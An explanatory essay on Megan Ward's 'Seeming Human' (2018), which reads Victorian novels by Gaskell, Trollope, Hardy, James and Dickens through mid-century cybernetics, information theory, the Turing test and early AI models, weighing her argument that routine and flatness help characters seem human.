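# Megan Ward's Seeming Human (2018): Victorian Realist Character Read Through Early Artificial Intelligence

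## Seeming human and being human: the book's central argument

Megan Ward's *Seeming Human: Artificial Intelligence and Victorian Realist Character* (2018) is a work of literary criticism about why characters in Victorian novels seem lifelike to readers. Ward reads novels by Elizabeth Gaskell, Margaret Oliphant, Anthony Trollope, Thomas Hardy and Henry James using theories that scientists and mathematicians devised between the 1940s and the 1960s, when they first tried to build machines that imitated human intelligence. She concludes that these characters seem human partly because of qualities that critics tend to call mechanical, such as routine, predictability and flatness.

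Ward specializes in British literature and the history of the novel at Oregon State University, where she also directs the Center for the Humanities, according to an Iowa State University lecture notice. Her work on the book's subject dates back to at least 2013, when she published an article on Victorian realism and cybernetics that is listed in IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science. A 2014 talk notice from p19 gives the book's working title as "Human Reproductions". Ohio State University Press published the 216-page hardback on 23 August 2018, and a paperback followed on 3 January 2022.

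The book has an introduction, four chapters and a short epilogue called "How a Machine Thinks . . .". Each chapter starts from one aspect of character that, in Ward's view, AI researchers also thought central to their machines. The chapter on development reads domestic fiction through cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication in animals and machines. The chapter on predictability uses information theory, which measures a message's information by how unpredictable it is. The third chapter reads Trollope's flat characters alongside the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's written answers from a person's. The last chapter, on mind, compares Hardy and James with two rival models of thinking: the perceptron, an early learning machine loosely based on nerve cells, and the physical symbol system, which treats thought as the manipulation of symbols by rule.

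### Flat characters, round characters and inner life

Realist novels aim to show ordinary life as it is, and their characters are written to seem lifelike, a quality critics call verisimilitude. Like other critics, Ward accepts that the great Victorian novelists achieved it, but she disagrees with the usual account of how they did so.

Much of the vocabulary for that account comes from the novelist E. M. Forster. In *Aspects of the Novel* (1927), he called a character flat when the author has built it around a single idea or quality, so that one sentence can express the whole person. Round characters are more complex, and Forster's test for roundness was whether a character can surprise the reader convincingly. He described a character who surprises without convincing as a flat one pretending to be round. Forster thought flat characters were easy to recognise and remember, so he did not mean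 the term purely as an insult. He also admitted that Dickens, whose characters are nearly all flat by this definition, still gives a feeling of human depth. He attributed this to Dickens's own vitality, which does little to explain how flat characters can produce that feeling.

Forster's test concerns a reader's expectations, so in principle a character could be round even if the novelist never showed what the character was thinking. Later histories of the novel tie roundness to interiority, the inner life of thought and feeling that a novel gives a character. Ward traces this emphasis at least as far back as the critic Ian Watt, who defined realism by its psychological direction. She thinks the idea was a commonplace by 2007, when George Levine described realism as a shift of focus to characters' interiority. Together, such statements form a story of progress in which novelists find better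 and better ways to portray the mind, and round characters replace flat ones. In this story, critics most prize free indirect discourse, third-person narration that takes on a character's private thoughts and turns of phrase.

Ward's picture of the field has some independent support. The British Society for Literature and Science's review of S. Pearl Brilmyer's *The Science of Character* quotes a very similar list of "long-recognized hallmarks" of realist character: interiority, individuality and the capacity for intellectual and moral growth. Brilmyer also wants to move away from that list, but she argues that a "new realism" of the late Victorian period replaced the old hallmarks with more physical ones, such as plasticity and impulsiveness. Her argument leaves the standard description of earlier realism largely intact, whereas Ward says it was incomplete even for earlier novelists such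 as Gaskell and Trollope.

Ward objects to how critics treat characters who do not fit the usual idea of realism. Some have dismissed them as stereotypes or vehicles for a moral, or called them sensational or flat. More sympathetic critics have defended them as deliberately antirealist, or as posthumanist, meaning that they unsettle the idea of the human altogether. Both responses exclude these characters from realism, and Ward wants to include them.

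### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the fact that people make both fictional characters and intelligent machines to appear human. In a passage that Silvana Colella quotes in *The Science of Fiction* (2023), an article on Ian McEwan's robot novel *Machines Like Me*, Ward describes each as "human-like but also not-human", and the two together as "copies that are also new originals". A portrait can be compared with its sitter, but a character in a novel usually has no such counterpart, and neither does a conversing machine. If they succeed, it is because people respond to them roughly as they would to a person.

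Ward uses this to accuse other critics of inconsistency. Scholars have long defended realism against the charge that it is politically conservative by pointing out that realist novels draw attention to their own artifice. Yet they rarely extend the point to characters. They still expect characters to resemble real people, and usually look for that resemblance in represented thought. Ward reasons that if a character is artificial from the start, a theory of artificial people might explain it at least as well as a theory of real ones.

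Early AI offers such a theory because the people building machines could not wait for philosophers to agree on what a mind is. They had to specify, in terms that a circuit or a program could carry out, what would count as human-like behaviour. The publisher's description of *Seeming Human* calls this "seeming—rather than being—human". The phrase fits Alan Turing best, since he set aside the question of whether machines think and proposed a test of their answers instead. It fits some others less well, such as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who formulated the physical symbol system. They held that handling symbols in the right way was sufficient for intelligent action itself, which is a claim about being intelligent. Ward's argument can probably accommodate this, because it needs only that the researchers specified how to produce human-like behaviour, and a critic can use those specifications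 without sharing the researchers' beliefs about minds.

The recipes then direct attention to things that histories of interiority pass over, which Ward lists as behaviour, connections, surfaces and perceptions. Suppose, to take an example that is not Ward's, that a novelist gives an elderly uncle one chair, one complaint about the draught and one joke, and brings all three back every evening for two hundred pages. The narrator never enters his thoughts, but readers come to know what he will do, much as they do with their own relatives. When he sits in a different chair one night, they notice at once and wonder what has happened. On the standard account the uncle is flat and therefore a minor achievement, but on Ward's approach the repetition is a technique that does much to make him seem like a person.

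So routine, predictability and flatness belong to realism. This conclusion has a mild version and a bold one. The mild version is that a character can have mechanical traits and still seem human. Few critics would deny this, and Forster already grants it in his remark about Dickens. The bold version is that mechanical traits help make a character seem human. Ward needs the bold version, since she says she is challenging assumptions about what makes a realist character seem real. But she does not claim that these traits produce the effect alone. She wants to find human-likeness in mechanicity (her word for machine-like qualities in a character) "as well as idiosyncrasy", and writes that her alternative history "tempers" the dominance of inner life. Free indirect discourse remains in that history as one way among others of making characters seem human.

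According to the publisher's description, critics missed these common mechanical traits because mechanicity is the element people least want to identify as human. Readers would rather see themselves in a character's private anguish than in a character's habits, so they call the habits unrealistic. This explanation is plausible, but it is a claim about motive and hard to check. Another possible explanation is that prose fiction can report a silent thought directly, which a stage play cannot easily do. Critics who wanted to say what was special about the novel therefore had a good reason to concentrate on interiority, whether or not machines made them uncomfortable. Ward's main conclusion survives even if this second explanation is right, because critics would still have overlooked the mechanical traits.

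The argument is weaker where it relies on the success of the machines. According to the same description, readers must turn to machines to understand characters because AI "produces human-like intelligence". That overstates what AI had achieved in the period Ward covers. The machines of the 1940s to the 1960s did a few narrow things, and the theories behind them were largely plans. Those theories are better treated as hypotheses about what makes something seem human than as proven methods. This may help Ward's argument, because Victorian novelists had already persuaded very large numbers of readers to care about artificial people, so their novels can serve as evidence for or against the hypotheses. But her case then depends mainly on her readings of particular novels, because the appeal to AI is not enough to support it.

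### Reading backwards from the machine

Ward calls the intelligent machine the "unexpected afterlife" of Victorian character. "Afterlife" could suggest that novelists influenced engineers, and it matters whether she means that.

For the most part, Ward seems to mean something more modest. She opens her introduction with questions that faced the founders of AI about whether intelligence lies in looking and acting like a human or in something more abstract, and how anyone might create it anew. She then observes that Victorian novelists had asked similar questions about character, including whether they could represent a self through the surfaces of the body or whether it was hidden inside. Her claim is that the two groups met the same problem about a century apart, which requires no contact between them. She then uses the engineers' answers to notice things in the novelists' practice.

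Some of Ward's wording suggests influence as well as a parallel. She calls the result an "alternate genealogy" of realist character and says that the machines "bear traces" of the characters who came before them. But in her introduction she names no engineer who took a technique from a novel and describes no route by which a technique might have passed from one to the other. The biographical note from Iowa State University goes further, saying that her research examines how Victorian realism continues to shape culture, including the development of AI. That note summarizes her career in one line for a lecture audience, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a finding of the 2018 book. *Seeming Human* is best read as making an interpretive claim about novels, along with a looser suggestion of inheritance. The interpretive claim would hold even if no AI researcher of the 1950s had ever opened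 a Victorian novel, though the suggestion of inheritance would then be hard to defend.

Ward's choice of period also sets her apart from the scholars she credits as inspiration. In her account, Alison Byerly, Jay Clayton and Richard Menke read Victorian literature as anticipating present-day ideas such as virtuality, networks and cyborgs. Ward focuses on the mid-twentieth century, which she considers under-studied and describes as both the afterlife of Victorian ideas and the past of our own.

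### Anachronism

Even in this limited form, Ward's argument is open to the obvious objection that it is anachronistic. Gaskell died in 1865 and could not have had a theory of cybernetics, and none of Ward's other novelists had access to the technologies she compares with their fiction. Menke's *Telegraphic Realism* is less open to this objection because Victorians used most of the technologies he discusses, from the penny post to the electric telegraph.

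Ward acknowledges that the Victorians did not think they were producing artificial intelligence, and that "they called it character". The introduction to *Digital Victorians*, a study of the nineteenth century and new media, defends this general type of work in a way that suits her method. It argues that reading the past through present concerns, though controversial, can reveal some aspects of the past that people at the time could not see. Economic historians, for example, explain sixteenth-century prices with the modern concept of inflation, and nobody objects that people at the time lacked the concept. Whether such a reading is justified depends on whether the claim is about what people thought or how something worked, and Ward's claims are mainly about how characters work.

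The objection still has some force because whether a character seems human depends on the reader, and readers change. A modern reader who has grown up around computers might find a predictable character lifelike for reasons that an 1860s reader would not have shared. To show that routine made characters lifelike for the Victorians, a critic would want evidence from Victorian reviews, letters or diaries, which a theory from the 1950s cannot provide.

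The comparison between characters and machines was not wholly foreign to the Victorian period, which also helps Ward's argument a little. Helen Small's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an essay on George Eliot and the German philosopher of technology Ernst Kapp, discusses Eliot's late book *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. Small points to the origin of the word "character" in engraving and printing, and suggests that Eliot deliberately displayed the technology of her own art to think about the future. Eliot's example shows that a Victorian writer could think of character as something technical, though one novelist near the end of her career cannot represent all of Victorian realism.

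### Circularity

The opposite and more awkward objection is that the founders of AI may have got their idea of the human partly from novels, or from a culture that novels had shaped. If so, a critic who uses AI to explain novels may only be recovering what came from novels in the first place. The "traces" that make Ward's genealogy interesting would also make AI less independent as evidence about the novels.

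Literature has entered AI directly in at least one well-known case. Joseph Weizenbaum named his 1960s chatbot ELIZA after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion* whom a phonetics professor trains to pass as a lady. Nina Beguš's *Artificial Humanities* (2025) covers Shaw's legacy, the Turing test and the Eliza effect (the tendency to attribute human understanding to a program) in a single chapter. The case shows that the worry is reasonable, but not that Trollope or Gaskell had any such influence, since Shaw's work is a play from 1913 and not a realist novel.

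The damage it does probably varies from theory to theory. Claude Shannon developed information theory for problems in signalling, and his equations seem to owe little to the Victorian novel, so if his ideas help explain a character, that result is fairly independent. The Turing test looks more vulnerable because its judge must infer a person from written words alone, much as readers of fiction do.

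Ward accepts the loop to some extent. She deliberately moves from novel to machine and back, saying that she excavates the mid-century models to "resuscitate" the characters whose traces they bear. This is harmless if she uses the models to find something in the text that critics of the novel had not already found. The argument becomes viciously circular if the only reason for calling a trait human-like is that an AI theorist said so.

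## Development and predictability: feedback and information in domestic fiction

Ward's method is useful only if theories about machines bring out something in the novels that critics had missed, and her first two chapters are an early test of that. The first is "Development: The Cybernetic Feedback Loop of Domestic Realism" and the second is "Predictability: The Informatics of Character". Domestic realism is realist fiction about families, courtship and running a house.

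The first chapter almost certainly focuses on Elizabeth Gaskell's *Wives and Daughters* (1864–66). Nancy Weyant's *Elizabeth Gaskell Bibliographic Supplement 2012-2019* (2020) records it as the Gaskell work that Ward discusses in *Seeming Human*. It also lists Ward's 2018 article in the journal *Genre*, "The Cybernetic Character of Domestic Realism", which covers the same novel and Gaskell's letters. The article is probably a version of the chapter, since their titles are so similar. The publisher names Margaret Oliphant among the book's novelists but does not say which chapter discusses her. Her domestic fiction would suit the first, but this is a guess.

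While finishing the book, Ward wrote a short essay that applies information theory to Dickens's *Bleak House*, and it is the best guide to her thinking in the second chapter. Dickens is not among the novelists the publisher lists, so the essay is good evidence of how Ward uses the theory but not of which novels she reads in the chapter.

### Feedback in the household

Technology and Society's *Reading Modernism Alongside Cybernetics* recounts how the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name, experimented with feedback and prediction during the Second World War. The usual example of feedback is a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and compares it with a setting. If the setting is 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the thermostat keeps the boiler on. It switches the boiler off when the room reaches 20 and on again when the room cools. The result of each action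 becomes the input for the next. Engineers call this negative feedback because each correction shrinks the gap between the result and the goal. The corrections are rarely perfect, since radiators stay hot after the boiler stops and the room overshoots a little.

A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without understanding warmth. Wiener and his colleagues called this kind of self-correcting behaviour purposeful in both animals and machines. Feedback therefore appeals to a critic who wants to explain lifelike characters without relying on their private thoughts.

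In her chapter title, Ward applies the idea of feedback to development, the way a character changes over a novel. On the more familiar account, a young heroine develops by discovering who she is. She misjudges someone, suffers for it and reaches a moment of insight that divides her earlier self from her later one. Feedback can change her without such a moment. She does something, the people around her react, and next time she does it a little differently. Each adjustment is too small to count as an event, but together they change her over several hundred pages.

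*Wives and Daughters* has plenty of material for such a reading, although this example is not Ward's. The heroine, Molly Gibson, is a country doctor's daughter whose mother died when she was three. LitCharts' *Wives and Daughters Summary* begins when Molly is about twelve and falls asleep in the garden during a party at the local great house, where a governess named Clare looks after her. Clare later marries Molly's father. EBSCO's character guide, *Wives and Daughters*, describes Clare as self-absorbed and Molly as selfless and unwavering in her principles.

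Soon after the wedding, the new Mrs Gibson decides to refurnish Molly's bedroom to match the one she is preparing for her own daughter, Cynthia. Molly begs to keep the old furniture, which had belonged to her mother. Mrs Gibson replies that people would accuse her of favouring Cynthia, and has the furniture replaced. Molly learns what objecting achieves and what harm it does. She also sees that quarrels at home make her father unhappy, and his peace becomes something like a set point that she adjusts her behaviour to maintain. Over the following chapters she argues less and smooths things over more.

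A thermostat can return a room to the same temperature for years without developing. If Molly's principles never waver, simple feedback explains how she stays the same person while her circumstances change, which is nearly the opposite of development. Wiener called feedback "learning" when the results of past actions change the general method of acting and not just the next action. A critic who wants feedback to explain growth needs this stronger version, and has to show that Molly acquires new ways of dealing with people as well as making new corrections.

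That reading would bear on an old disagreement about Gaskell. Some critics think her naive young heroines mature only outwardly, in physical and social ways, while others find a change of personality beneath the change in behaviour. If development consists of revised ways of behaving, the outward change is itself real development and doesn't need a deeper change behind it.

Molly herself might not agree. When Roger Hamley, a squire's son, advises her to put her father's happiness before her own, she answers that it will be very dull to have killed herself, as it were, and to live only as other people like. Gaskell has her heroine complain, in effect, about turning into a thermostat. Readers probably find Molly lifelike both because she adapts and because she minds adapting, which fits Ward's modest claim that mechanical traits work alongside inner life.

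Henry James's 1866 review of Gaskell's novel shows how one Victorian reader responded to it, which a theory from the 1940s cannot do. James wrote that "the hours given to its perusal seem like hours actually spent" among Gaskell's people. According to a book excerpt on the Barnes & Noble site, he also stressed her skill with "domestic facts", but its writer argues that he could not forget that the novelist was a woman. His praise of domestic facts may reflect what he expected from women as much as what made Molly convincing to him.

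### An earlier attempt with Cranford

Ward had already applied the theory to Gaskell in an early article, "Our Posthuman Past: Victorian Realism, Cybernetics, and the Problem of Information", published in *Configurations*, a journal of literature, science and technology. IsisCB dates the article to 2013, while Weyant dates it to 2012. It is about *Cranford*, Gaskell's comic novel about a small town run by genteel and mostly unmarried women.

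The article seems to be a forerunner of the book rather than a draft of any one chapter. Its title joins cybernetics and information in a single problem, whereas the book gives each its own chapter. Weyant also does not list *Cranford* among the works discussed in *Seeming Human*. The larger argument may have come later, since the article was already in print when the 2014 talk notice from p19 described Ward's book project as a re-examination of "the rise of interiority through the history of AI".

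*Cranford*, again not Ward's example, shows why the two ideas belong together. In the opening chapter the ladies explain that a social call must last no longer than a quarter of an hour. Since everyone has the rule in mind, nobody raises an absorbing subject, and they keep to short sentences of small talk. The rule regulates behaviour much as a thermostat regulates heat, so the conversation contains almost nothing that the visitors could not have guessed. Because the town is so regular, it is scandalised when Captain Brown moves there and talks loudly in the street about being poor, which a Cranford lady would never do.

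### Measuring predictability

Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, put a number on that difference in 1948. He wanted to know how much capacity a telephone or telegraph line needs, and for that purpose the meaning of a message is irrelevant. What matters is how many other messages the sender might have sent and how likely each one was. His measure, known as entropy, is

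H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible message, and −log₂ p is the surprise of that message, which is large when the message is unlikely and zero when it is certain. The formula multiplies each message's surprise by its probability and adds up the results, giving the average surprise in units called bits.

Suppose, in an example that is not Ward's, that readers think a character at a dinner party is equally likely to speak or stay silent. Each outcome then has a surprise of 1 bit, so the average is also 1 bit. If the character instead stays silent nine times in ten, silence has a surprise of only 0.15 bits and speech 3.32 bits, and the weighted average is about 0.47 bits. The quiet guest is less informative than the unpredictable one on most evenings, but when the quiet guest speaks, readers get over three times as much information as from anything the unpredictable guest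 does.

Regular behaviour makes small departures significant, as when the uncle sits in a different chair one night. This is consistent with Forster's view, because a character who never departs from routine tells readers nothing new by either his test or Shannon's measure.

Ward goes further in *Charles Dickens in 1948*, an essay for the online journal b2o. She argues that Forster measures predictability within one person, in terms of knowledge, secrets and revelations, while Shannon's version suits a novel with many linked characters. She uses Shannon's phrase "residue of influence" for the effect of earlier signals on the next one. In English spelling, for example, a *q* makes a *u* almost certain. Ward looks for similar effects between characters, where a line or an image belonging to one changes what readers expect of another.

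### Lady Dedlock's portrait

Ward's best example is Lady Dedlock's portrait in *Bleak House*. Lady Dedlock is a fashionable woman who meets almost everything with the same bored composure. She had a daughter before her marriage and believes the child died. The daughter is Esther Summerson, one of the novel's two narrators, who has grown up without knowing who her mother is. Guppy, a law clerk who has met Esther in London, tours Chesney Wold, the Dedlocks' country house. He stops in front of the portrait, convinced that he knows Lady Dedlock, although he has never seen her.

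Ward follows an unauthorized copy of Lady Dedlock's portrait from a printed annual to the wall of another clerk, Jobling. Dickens calls it a "speaking likeness". Ward thinks the picture does more than give strangers a false sense of closeness, as a celebrity's photographs might today, because the likeness establishes Lady Dedlock's relationship to Esther. Eventually the picture even becomes a version of Esther, whom Guppy describes as the "image imprinted on my art", dropping the *h* from "heart" and so turning her into a picture as well.

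The reading is persuasive on its main point. Before Guppy sees the portrait, Esther's mother could be almost anyone, and afterwards one answer is far more likely than the rest. This narrowing is information in Shannon's sense, and readers get it from a painted surface rather than from Lady Dedlock's thoughts. The contrast with Forster is less convincing. The portrait matters because it exposes a secret, and Ward says Forster's kind of predictability measures secrets, so the difference is mostly in how readers find out.

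Her other example is Harold Skimpole, who lives off his friends and excuses himself by calling himself a mere child. The catchphrase makes him one of the most predictable people in the novel. Ward points out that the idea of childishness also links him to Charley, a girl whose childhood is much graver than his, to the Smallweeds, who seem always to have been old, and to Esther, whose guardian compares her to the little old woman in a nursery rhyme. It also recalls the family Skimpole neglects, the boy Jo whom he abandons, and Lady Dedlock, who calls her maid Rosa "my child" in place of the daughter she lost. Readers can be nearly sure that Skimpole will call himself a child, but they cannot easily guess where the idea will appear next.

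This explains how a flat character can contribute to a lifelike novel. Ward attributes the sense of knowing someone to connections spread across many characters, whereas critics usually attribute it to a gradually revealed inner life. A novel with dozens of characters cannot give each of them a rich mind, and Ward's account covers those who lack one, whom a theory based on interiority does little to explain. Ward also distinguishes her approach from other studies of Dickens's networks, which she says tend to treat the network either as historical context, such as the railway, or as a universal form made of hubs and nodes.

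### Do the technical terms explain anything?

A sceptic could reply that "feedback" and "information" are just new names for habit and social pressure, and for surprise, respectively. Cybernetics is open to this objection because it adapts so easily to new subjects. *Why Is Cybernetics Still Alive?*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, attributes its long life among social scientists largely to its use as a "theoretical Rosetta Stone". If feedback only means that people react to one another, then any conversation is feedback, and a term that applies so widely may not explain much.

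"Feedback" in its strict sense is more informative than everyday terms such as "habit" or "social pressure." A person in a feedback loop changes course when an attempt goes badly, whereas a person with a habit repeats the action whatever the result. Social pressure usually suggests a force acting on a person from outside, but in a loop the person's response also changes the pressure. Late in *Wives and Daughters*, the town gossips about Molly because people have seen her meeting a man in secret, when in fact she was helping Cynthia. Lady Harriet, an earl's daughter, then walks Molly up and down the main street for everyone to see, and the gossip weakens. Treating this as feedback usefully leads a reader to ask what the town observes, which standard it applies and what would correct its opinion. The explanation would be stronger if Ward could identify characters in domestic fiction who do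 not develop in this way, such as one who changes all at once through a religious conversion, and show that they seem less real.

Feedback does not explain, however, who chooses the setting, which is the central question in Steenbergh's study of Charlotte Brontë, *The Male Gaze and Masochism* (2024). Steenbergh argues that Victorian ideals of the lady, enforced by the way men look at women, threaten to turn Brontë's heroines into automata, and criticizes Ward for overlooking sensation and the gendered body. When Jane Eyre asks Rochester whether he thinks she is "an automaton", she is insisting that she has feelings. Other people demand mechanical behaviour of a woman, and she proves herself human by refusing it. The example does not refute Ward, since Jane is describing herself and not explaining why readers believe in her. But a full account of Molly's adjustments would have to explain why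 a daughter makes so many and her father so few.

The case for information is more mixed, because Shannon left meaning out and Ward's examples depend on it. Skimpole's "child" connects with Jo and Rosa because readers understand what children are and what adults owe them. Shannon's equations would show only that the word had recurred. Ward does no calculations. Similarly, *Shannon's Information Theory, AI, and Fiction*, an essay in *Australian Literary Studies*, relies on a close reading of Shannon's 1948 paper instead of its mathematics.

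Shannon's mathematics would have sharpened Ward's argument. It implies that a signal cannot, on average, carry more information about something else than it carries in total. If Skimpole is certain to call himself a child, readers learn nothing about anyone when he does. They can get information from the word only where they did not expect it, such as in Lady Dedlock's remark to her maid. The theory therefore supports Ward's point about surprising connections, but not the idea that a catch-phrase is informative in itself.

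It also leaves open whose expectations count. A telegraph engineer can estimate probabilities from thousands of messages, but *Bleak House* is a single novel, and someone rereading it already knows who Esther's mother is. Ted Underwood, who studies literature with computers, notes that researchers have usually measured surprise in fiction by tracking changes in a story's wording, and that nobody knows how closely this matches what readers feel. He suggests asking a language model to continue a story and comparing its version with the original. A similar experiment could test Ward's claim about character by asking one group of readers to predict what Skimpole or Molly does next and another to rate how real each of them seems. If predictability helps make characters lifelike, some of the most predictable ones should also be rated highly, even when the narrator never enters their thoughts.

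## Flatness and mind: Trollope, Hardy and James beside Turing

Anthony Trollope's characters are among the most predictable in Victorian fiction, and Ward gives him her longest chapter, the thirty-page "Flatness: Trollope, Turing, and the Art of Imitation". The next chapter, "Mind: Hardy, James, and Theories of Artificial Mind", covers Thomas Hardy and Henry James, who are the hardest case for her thesis because critics usually praise them for interiority. The chapter titles don't name any novels, so the scenes below from *The Warden*, *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* and *The Portrait of a Lady* illustrate her approach but may not be ones she uses.

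### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began by asking whether machines can think, but set the question aside and proposed a game instead. To answer the question, he would have needed definitions of "machine" and "think". If he took those from ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he thought absurd.

In the first version of Turing's imitation game, which involves no machine, an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room, ideally by teleprinter so that voices and handwriting don't reveal who is who. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which one is the woman. She tries to help the interrogator answer correctly, while the man tries to cause a mistake. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can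 type the same words.

Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. If interrogators choose wrongly in 30 of 100 games against a man, a machine that also misleads them about 30 times has played as well as he did. Scholars disagree about whether the machine should pass for a woman or simply for a human being. Rhee, in *Misidentification's Promise*, thinks Turing meant a woman, although in the popular version of the test the machine only has to pass for a human.

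If she is right, the man and the machine both have to imitate a kind of person that neither of them is. In Turing's sample answer, the man claims that his hair is shingled, a short style for women, and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The answer is convincing because it is typical, and a stranger, more individual reply might well have raised suspicion.

Turing also makes the machine's sample answers unimpressive on purpose, since to seem human it has to share most people's limitations. It declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge because it "never could write poetry", then takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes deliberately, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*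 dismisses the addition exchange as useless for telling people from machines, since either could do the sum in that time, but this reasoning does not account for the error.

### Trollope's typical people

In her introduction, Ward describes her characters as "feedback loops, information systems, flat fakers, or networked bodies". The list seems to follow the order of her chapters, so the "flat fakers" are presumably Trollope's. Her defence of them appears to rest on the art of imitation in the chapter's title. A player in Turing's game succeeds by saying what the right kind of person would say, and the interrogator can judge only the words. By that standard, an archdeacon in a novel succeeds if he talks and behaves as an archdeacon would, even if a single sentence could sum him up.

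Trollope's plots often depend on a similar kind of judgement. In *The Prime Minister*, to give an example that is not Ward's, London society has to decide whether Ferdinand Lopez is a gentleman. Nobody knows where he comes from, so people judge him by his clothes, manners and conversation, and for a while he passes as one.

Three of Trollope's contemporaries found his ordinary, typical characters lifelike, and their responses are a kind of evidence that a theory from 1950 cannot supply. An essay in Caveat Lector quotes Nathaniel Hawthorne, who thought Trollope's world as real as if a giant had cut "a great lump out of the earth" and put it under glass with its inhabitants still going about their business. It also quotes an anonymous 1863 reviewer of *Rachel Ray*, who found the characters too lifelike and wished that fiction would offer more than "accurate likenesses of the common run" of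 people. The Hedgehog Review (2024) cites an 1857 critic who admired Trollope's talent for drawing "the second-class of good people", meaning characters who are honest without being noble.

Henry James was less generous and thought Trollope's "flatnesses" left him slightly below the greatest novelists, according to *Reading Anthony Trollope*, an essay on the critic Rohan Maitzen's website. James was writing decades before Forster defined flat characters, and he seems to have meant an evenness across the novels, which he compared to a Dutch landscape. His complaint is about greatness, and a novel can be lifelike without being great. Ward's case is stronger if she separates the two questions, because she can then accept James's ranking and still maintain that Trollope's characters seem human.

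Trollope characterizes Septimus Harding, the hero of *The Warden* (1855), partly through a repeated gesture. Harding, a mild clergyman who runs an almshouse, loves the cello. When a conversation distresses him, he plays an imaginary one, usually with small movements he tries to hide. Late in the novel he visits Sir Abraham Haphazard, the attorney-general, and announces that he will resign his comfortable post because he no longer believes he has a right to the money. As he speaks, he stands up and plays the invisible cello with huge sweeps of his arm. Sir Abraham has never met him before, and Trollope writes that "the meaning of these wild gesticulations was lost upon him".

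Readers do understand the gesture, because they have seen it many times and know how small it usually is. It moves them although it is the most mechanical thing about Harding. He is not perfectly flat, since his resignation is convincing even though it surprises nearly everyone, but Trollope needs the routine to show how hard it is for him to resign.

The scene supports Ward's general thesis better than the comparison with Turing. Sir Abraham is in roughly the interrogator's position, since he must judge a stranger from what he observes in a short conversation, and he fails to understand it. Readers understand it because they have known Harding for most of a novel. Predictability, which Ward discusses in her second chapter, explains this better than imitation does. Turing contributes the narrower idea that a convincing performance may be enough by itself.

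Trollope also had a mechanical way of working. In *An Autobiography* (1883) he recalls starting at half past five each morning, with his watch in front of him, and requiring himself to write 250 words every quarter of an hour. Ward's argument does not appear to depend on this routine, which would be poor evidence about his characters anyway, because a novelist can write a spontaneous character to a strict timetable. Trollope himself saw no conflict between working by the clock and using his imagination. Gao, in *Virtual Play and the Victorian Novel*, quotes his remark that he had "so realised the place", his invented cathedral city of Barchester, that its pavements were familiar to his footsteps.

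### Two theories of mind

Neither of the machines in Ward's fourth chapter has to fool anyone. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s as a model of how a brain might learn to recognise things. In its simplest form it takes a set of inputs, such as signals from light sensors, and multiplies each input x by a weight w. It responds "yes" if the total passes a threshold θ:

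w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

When the answer is wrong, a rule raises or lowers the weights on the inputs that were active, and the machine tries again. In a 1958 demonstration, a computer simulating a perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty attempts. Nobody had given it a definition of "left", and what it learned was spread across the weights.

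Allen Newell and Herbert Simon started from reasoning. Their Logic Theorist of 1956 stored logical statements as strings of symbols and used rules to turn one string into another. Given a theorem, it searched backwards for statements from which the theorem would follow, and it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. Newell and Simon didn't name the general idea the physical symbol system until the mid-1970s, slightly after the period Ward covers, but the programs behind it date from the 1950s.

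Each approach was weak where the other was strong. Church Life Journal's *What Will a Future with Androids Among Us Look Like?* explains that symbolic methods were clumsy at identifying objects on camera or interpreting recorded speech, tasks researchers had once expected to be easier than chess.

Ward describes the perceptron as a "web of embodied sense perceptions" and the symbol system as "abstracted cognition". She probably pairs the perceptron with Hardy and the symbol system with James, because she names them in that order and the pairing suits the novelists.

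Hardy often presents a state of mind as the sum of what a body is sensing. In *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* (1891), Tess, a dairymaid, hears Angel Clare playing a harp on a summer evening and creeps towards him through a neglected garden. Hardy describes the pollen, the smell of the weeds, the snails cracking under her feet and the slime on her hands. The music brings tears to her eyes. Hardy gives her almost no thoughts that she could put into words, but few readers would deny that she has an inner life. It consists of many small impressions arriving together, none of which explains the tears by itself.

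The perceptron is a helpful comparison up to that point because it also reaches a response without a stated reason. But a perceptron sorts its inputs into classes and learns from correction, and Tess does neither in the garden. A critic could also explain the scene without a machine. The British Society for Literature and Science's review of S. Pearl Brilmyer's book on Victorian character, which discusses Hardy's *The Well-Beloved*, describes her argument that later Victorian novelists drew on contemporary research into sensation and perception. This explanation has the advantage that Hardy could have read the research. To justify using the perceptron, a critic would have to show that it explains something nineteenth-century physiology does not, such as how Tess's responses change as she learns from being wrong about people.

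### Isabel Archer at the drawing-room door

James seems further from any machine, and *The Portrait of a Lady* (1881) contains one of the most admired accounts of thinking in English fiction. Isabel Archer, a rich young American, has married Gilbert Osmond, a widower with a daughter, Pansy. She met him through her friend Madame Merle. In chapter 40, Isabel comes home and stops at the drawing-room door. Osmond and Madame Merle are inside and have not heard her. They have fallen silent and are looking at each other, Osmond sitting and Madame Merle standing.

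Isabel first notices that Osmond is sitting while Madame Merle stands. A man with his manners would not normally do this unless he knew the lady so well that he no longer bothered with formality. James does not spell out this reasoning. He writes that the scene "made an image, lasting only a moment, like a sudden flicker of light", and that it struck Isabel as "something detected". The moment ends when Osmond jumps up.

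Two chapters later Isabel sits by the fire until long after midnight, going over her marriage. Almost nothing happens. She recalls how Osmond charmed her, what she failed to notice and how he came to hate her for having ideas of her own. At the end she is still remembering the sight of her husband and Madame Merle together, but she does not work out what it means. Osmond's sister tells her only much later that the two were once lovers and that Madame Merle is Pansy's mother.

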